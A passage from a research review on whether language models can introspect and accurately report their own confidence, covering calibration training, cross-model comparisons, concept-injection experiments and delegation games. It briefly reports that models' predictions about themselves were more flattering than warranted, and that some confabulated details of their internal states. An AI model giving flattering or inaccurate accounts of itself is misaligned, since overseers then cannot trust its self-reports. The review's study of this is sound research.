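A prediction of 0.9 would give Z = 0.84, and a prediction of 0.5 would give 1. During training, the model writes several responses to each question. Responses whose ratings match better than the group's average get extra weight, which is multiplied by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns more from good ratings whose quality it predicted accurately. Its predictions also help choose the training questions, half from those where it predicts its confidence will match best and half from those where it predicts the worst match.

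The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, then tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means stated confidence matches consistency perfectly.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction weights | 0.84 | 0.83 |

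Even with a prompt designed to improve the match, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. The trained models also got better at predicting their own match as training went on.

Much of the multiplier's effect could come from giving good responses more weight, whatever the model predicts about them. In the example, the multiplier is 1.84 for a poor prediction and 2 for a perfect one, while leaving it out is the same as multiplying by 1. Comparing it with a constant multiplier of about the same size would show how much the predictions themselves contribute.

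The transfer from PopQA to mathematics makes it unlikely that the models only memorised which topics make their answers vary. They could still have learned general signs of a hard question, because the researchers compared ratings with samples but didn't test whether changing an internal state changes the rating. The training shows what models can learn to report, but it gives little evidence about where an untrained model's ratings come from.

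A model's rating of its own confidence rating measures how well that confidence matches its sampled answers, rather than how uncertain it is about the probability itself. Suppose a model is asked to translate "kichwa", divides its answers evenly between "head" and "tail", and states a confidence of 50%. Its stated confidence matches its samples, so it should be certain of the match, even though its probability interval for "head" should still run from near 0 to near 1.

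## Do the reports come from self-knowledge or from other cues?

A model's stated doubt about "kichwa" may be a report of its own state, or it may be based only on the facts that the word is Swahili and that language models often get Swahili wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on whether models monitor and regulate their own processing. It finds no agreed definition of that ability and no agreement on whether models have it.

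### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection. The table applies them to a model's doubt about "kichwa".

| Criterion | What it requires of a report of doubt | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model really is in doubt | The model says it doesn't know the word but translates it correctly every time |
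| Grounding | The doubt causes the report, so removing the doubt would change the report | The model says it is unsure because the word is Swahili, and would say so even after learning the word |
| Internality | The doubt acts on the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written | The model writes "head, or maybe tail", reads this back and reports doubt |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in doubt before or while it reports this | Two competing answers lead the model to write "head or tail", but nothing inside it has registered the conflict |

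Accuracy is the easiest criterion to check, but it is the weakest evidence of self-knowledge. Lindsey gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so, without examining its own architecture. Its report is accurate but ungrounded. Similarly, a model can accurately report doubt about an obscure question without checking its own knowledge, because most models get obscure questions wrong.

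The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have tested it directly. If researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the steering made "love" a likely next word. Lindsey therefore asks questions that can't be answered with the implanted word, such as whether the model notices anything unusual. Asking for a confidence rating has some of the same advantage. Being split between "head" and "tail" doesn't by itself make "20%" a likely next word, so some part of the model has to convert the conflict into a number.

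A model's hidden states probably encode how hard a question would look to anyone, and steering that information could change the model's stated confidence. The report would then depend on an internal state, but not on the one it describes, the model's own chance of being right. Comparing models can help detect this, because a report based on general difficulty should predict other models' accuracy about as well as that of the model that made it.

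### Twenty models with one idea of what is hard

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) made this comparison with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By "individuated" they mean specific to one model. Their questions came from six benchmarks: SQuAD without its passages, MMLU-Pro, LegalBench (legal reasoning), MATH and Omni-MATH (mathematics), and SciCode (scientific programming).

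The model gave each judgement as a single yes or no, at a temperature of 0. Before an attempt, it judged whether it could answer without some additional context that it couldn't see. After an attempt, it judged whether it could have answered without the context, but only for questions it had answered correctly with full information. LegalBench had only the judgements made before an attempt.

Models differ in how readily they answer yes, which hides agreement about difficulty. Suppose one model answers yes to 80% of questions and another answers yes to 30%, all of which are also in the first model's 80%. The two models could be ranking the questions identically, but the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each answer as showing whether a hidden continuous score passed the model's own threshold.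 In this example, the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how many separate scales are needed to explain the correlations. On SQuAD, one scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. One scale also stood out on MMLU-Pro, and two did on LegalBench. Mathematics and programming had no single dominant scale, but Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

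Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and one scale also explained about 68% of the variation in which SQuAD questions they got right. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would therefore agree with the others most of the time, so a shared scale doesn't by itself show that models lack self-knowledge. Testing for self-knowledge requires questions that some models get right and others get wrong.

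#### Does the more confident model do better?

If Claude's stated confidence on a question is higher than Gemini's, Claude should be more likely to get it right. For every pair of models, Moran and Whiting correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in performance across questions. This "pairwise calibration" is positive if the more confident model tends to do better, and 0 if the difference in confidence doesn't predict the difference in performance. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

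Subtracting one model's judgement from another's cancels whatever the two share. To measure this shared part, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its own result. The two judgements in a pair were then about different questions, so the shared part didn't cancel. On every benchmark except MATH, the shuffled data gave clearly higher correlations than the real data. Most of the useful information in a model's confidence is therefore also in the other models' confidence.

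Even the small remainder mostly reflected differences in overall ability. If one model refuses every question and always says it can't answer, subtracting its results and judgements from another model's leaves the other model's unchanged. The pair then gets a good score if the other model is well calibrated. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation vanished on every benchmark except MATH.

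The shared scale isn't a very good guide to difficulty either. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on the performance scale. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which 10% to 90% of models said yes and 10% to 90% succeeded. Some drop was inevitable, since leaving out the easiest and hardest questions weakens almost any such correlation. They suggest that the models were reacting to surface features such as length and vocabulary.

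#### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, differences in confidence still predicted differences in performance between equally accurate models. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason, where the median was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect.

The researchers found that reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it. A model that has just worked out an answer has a good basis for saying yes, but its yes isn't evidence that it can sense its own ability without trying the problem. The judgement fails the internality criterion because it depends on written work that anyone could read. If both models in a pair could check in this way, that would also explain why pairs of reasoning models showed no effect.

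### What a single yes or no can miss

A model that is 51% inclined to say yes gives the same answer at temperature 0 as one that is 99% inclined. Moran and Whiting acknowledge this, and they also asked a representative model for each benchmark each question 20 times at a higher temperature. The share of yes answers predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.73. The average of one judgement from each model did better in six of seven comparisons and almost tied in the other. The comparison somewhat favours this average, because averaging over different models removes individual biases that remain when one model answers 20 times.

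The text that models wrote before saying yes or no also contained information that wasn't reflected in their judgements. A simple classifier beat the repeated judgements on three of the six benchmarks. It used basic features of the question and counts of features of the text, such as hedges and words like "stuck" or "guess". On LegalBench it scored 0.79 for Gemini Flash, against 0.47 for the model's own judgements. But a classifier that used only the question features scored 0.66 there, so part of this information was again about the question rather than the model.

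Timing may matter more than the format of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the signal behind Gemma's ratings forms after the answer, mainly from its last token, so a judgement made before any attempt can't draw on it. Moran and Whiting's later judgements don't test that signal well either, because the models judge whether extra context was necessary for a correct answer, not whether a particular answer is correct. Their results are strong evidence that models have no sense of their own ability that they can put into words before trying, but much weaker evidence about a model's assessment of an answer it has just given.

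*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fits this reading. In that study, the researchers showed the models an earlier answer to rate, and the ratings were still linked to abstention after the researchers controlled for question difficulty.

Any capable model might still assess an answer the same way as the model that wrote it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. The two models were about equally good at judging Qwen's answers, and also at judging Llama's. If each model had private information about its own answers, it should have judged them better than the other model did.

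#### How much is there to know?

If models hardly differ, finding that a model has no advantage in predicting its own correctness is weaker evidence against self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this point about probes, comparing those trained on a model's own hidden states with those trained on another model's. When models share patterns of right and wrong answers, the other model's hidden states can predict them too, which may mask any private knowledge. Even an advantage may reflect better representations rather than private knowledge. When a model's own hidden states did have an advantage on a random sample of questions, that model was also better at predicting other models' correctness.

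Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much self-knowledge could help a model predict its own behaviour. They had twelve models, including frontier ones, predict how they would behave on nine evaluations, covering accuracy by subject, giving in to pushback and misusing tools. For accuracy by subject, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so even perfect self-knowledge would hardly improve a prediction. For the evaluations of whether agents follow policies, about 97% was specific to one model.

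Even where there was more to know, the predictions rarely reflected anything specific to the model making them. After seeing the exact test questions, models predicted their own behaviour with an average correlation of 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted it slightly better (0.28), and the average of other models' answers about themselves did better still (0.35). Asking a model about itself did consistently make its answers more flattering. These are mostly predictions of behaviour rather than reports of doubt, but they suggest that the pattern extends beyond trivia and yes/no questions.

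### Words that models know but can't produce

A harder test is whether models can report why they are failing. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word. They looked at words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" every time when the right word was "unilateralism". It could still pick the right word from four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". But when the researchers rejected its wrong answer and asked about the word, the model replied that it didn't know the word.

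When given the correct first letter, the models produced 62% of the English words they had failed on, compared with 11% in another round of attempts without a hint. They may have searched for a word that fit both the definition and the letter instead of recalling a stored one. Either way, many of the failures weren't simply due to not knowing the word.

The models could answer that a word was on the tip of the tongue, meaning that they felt they knew it but couldn't retrieve it, or that they didn't know it. These answers didn't distinguish words they could recognise from words they couldn't. The odds of a tip-of-the-tongue answer were 1.06 times as high for recognisable words as for the others, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. How often models gave this answer depended mainly on their family. In a wider comparison of 14 models, the number of tip-of-the-tongue answers in English ranged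 from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, although the number of recognisable words they failed to produce varied only fourfold.

Before trying to name a word, the models also rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recognising it. The rating didn't predict whether they would name the word, but when the question had a yes/no answer, the probability they gave to "Yes" did, as did a probe on their hidden states. So a model's internal computation can contain information that its stated rating leaves out.

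But the average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failures better than any of the probes did. The probes may therefore have been detecting difficulty common to all the models, and the models' reports might reflect the same thing. For this reason, Xia and colleagues treat the probe as a practical warning sign rather than evidence of self-knowledge.

### Confidence that another model can reconstruct

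When a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning may express its uncertainty. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained to reason like the much larger DeepSeek-R1, on 270 questions. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off at a limit or adding "Wait" to make it continue.

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.85. Better answers can't explain all of the gain, because on factual questions 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed.

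They then gave the reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in the text and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to settle on each. The entropy of these estimates detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report and must first write out alternative answers. They think its rating then summarises how varied those answers are, much as semantic entropy does with separate samples.

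The experiment shows that a reader with only the text can do about as well as the model, but not that the model relied on the text. The two scores have a correlation of 0.57, so they can differ substantially even if they are equally good at finding errors. DeepSeek also had instructions to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in the printed example it writes "My confidence is high" well before the final rating. A reader could use such a judgement even if it originally came from an internal state.

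The conclusion that there is no hidden confidence also seems too strong for factual questions, where an AUROC of 0.66 without any reasoning is well above chance. Gemma 3 27B's ratings, also given without reasoning, did slightly better. Magistral Small does reason first, but moving hidden states between prompts still changed its rating. Written alternatives and internal signals probably both contribute. If so, we can't tell from an accurate rating after long reasoning which one produced it.

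### Using confidence without stating it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports by adapting tests for animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model with access to its own confidence should answer the questions it finds easy and delegate the hard ones.

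Ackerman tested 17 models released since early 2024, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on science and factual questions in two formats. Ackerman measured whether a model's decisions to delegate followed its earlier performance, controlling for the question's topic, length and other signs of difficulty. When token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

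Many models showed a significant effect, and newer ones generally did better. But the correlation between correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. The decision's correlation with the entropy of a model's earlier answer probabilities, a more direct measure of its uncertainty, reached nearly 0.5. Cues about difficulty often mattered as much, and models sometimes used them badly. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, and it did so on two of the four question sets.

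The controls cover how hard a question looks and how hard people would find it, but not how hard other language models find it. Moran and Whiting's results make this gap more important. Some questions are easy for graduates and hard for nearly every model, and a model could have learned to recognise them. Adding the other 16 models' accuracy as a control would show how much of the effect is specific to the model making the decision.

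A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. In a control condition, Ackerman instead told the model that the answer had been lost. Many models changed their answer more often when told it was wrong. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of the simpler strategies Ackerman considered, such as choosing at random, could explain this difference on either set of multiple-choice questions. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

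The games show that some models act on information related to their own uncertainty when nobody asks them to describe it. This makes it less likely that the models are just repeating what people write about doubt. But Ackerman didn't alter any internal state, so the games don't meet the grounding criterion.

### Detecting an implanted state

Lindsey tested grounding by creating the internal state that the model had to report. For example, Lindsey implanted the idea of shouting by steering a model with the difference between its hidden states for text in capital letters and for ordinary text. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

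When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. Across 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the standard models claimed to detect anything. The models often reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey warns that the models may still confabulate other details, such as describing the thought as "overly intense".

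Models can detect a state without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 14% of the concepts correctly. 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

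Some of the detections may come from a tendency to say yes. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the detection rate in the layers the researchers considered most reliable, so a tendency to say yes can't account for the whole effect.

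#### Unusual states and unusual prompts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting anything odd, whether in its hidden states or in its prompt. They added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its hidden states alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought in this condition too when the only other option was no intervention. Even with a third option for manipulated text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of intervention apart.

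Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection to experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learn from examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one version, a simple classifier given only the input tokens' initial embeddings did about as well as the model. In another, Singh and colleagues derived the labels from a direction unrelated to the text's meaning, and the models did little better than always choosing the most common label. That control may be too strict, because a system could have access to its meaningful states without being able to report an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers.

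The confusion between prompts and injections is stronger evidence against the claim that models can identify what caused their hidden states than against the claim that they can detect those states. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread presumably changes its hidden states, perhaps in much the same way as injecting "bread" does. A model that monitored those states would detect something unusual in both cases but could still be wrong about the cause.

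*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of how detection works, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to unusual changes in many different directions and suppress a second group of features, which otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The circuit is absent from the base model. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, reliable detection first appears after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

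This makes a general bias towards "yes" an unlikely explanation and shows that the model's report depends causally on the injected state. Singh and colleagues accept the analysis as a step forward but say it can't settle their main objection, because every output of a language model depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a review as negative uses an internal representation of the review's tone, and nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own processing and has its own characteristic failures, such as badly wrong confidence in a correct answer. A detector for unusual activity might be such a process or part of ordinary text processing, and the circuit found so far is compatible with both.

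### Which reports of doubt are grounded?

The evidence for self-knowledge is strongest for Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings, because changing the model's stored state changes the ratings even when the question and answer stay the same. The model wrote no reasoning, so the effect didn't come through text it had written.

General difficulty alone also explains these ratings poorly. Steering just before the answer had no effect on the rating, although a model could already have computed how hard the question looks by then. The stored state seems to be an assessment of the answer. The rating is therefore a grounded report of an internal judgement, but this falls short of self-knowledge because another model might judge the same question and answer equally well. Swapping in states from questions that this model gets wrong and most others get right, or the reverse, would help to show whether the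 judgement uses information that only this model has.

The injection experiments establish grounding for reports that something unusual has happened, which are different from reports of uncertainty. Macar and colleagues found one hint of a connection with doubt. The direction that best separated the concepts Gemma detected from those it missed had words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. But this result is about which injected concepts the model detects, and doesn't show that the model can report being confused.

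None of the grounded reports concerns second-order uncertainty. Gemma rates whether an answer is right, and nobody has traced a stated probability interval to an internal state. Xia and colleagues came closest to testing whether models can report the reason for their doubt, and their models couldn't distinguish a word they were failing to retrieve from one they didn't know. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that a model might correctly detect that something is wrong with its answer but then guess whether the problem is the question or its own knowledge, as Qwen guessed "apple".
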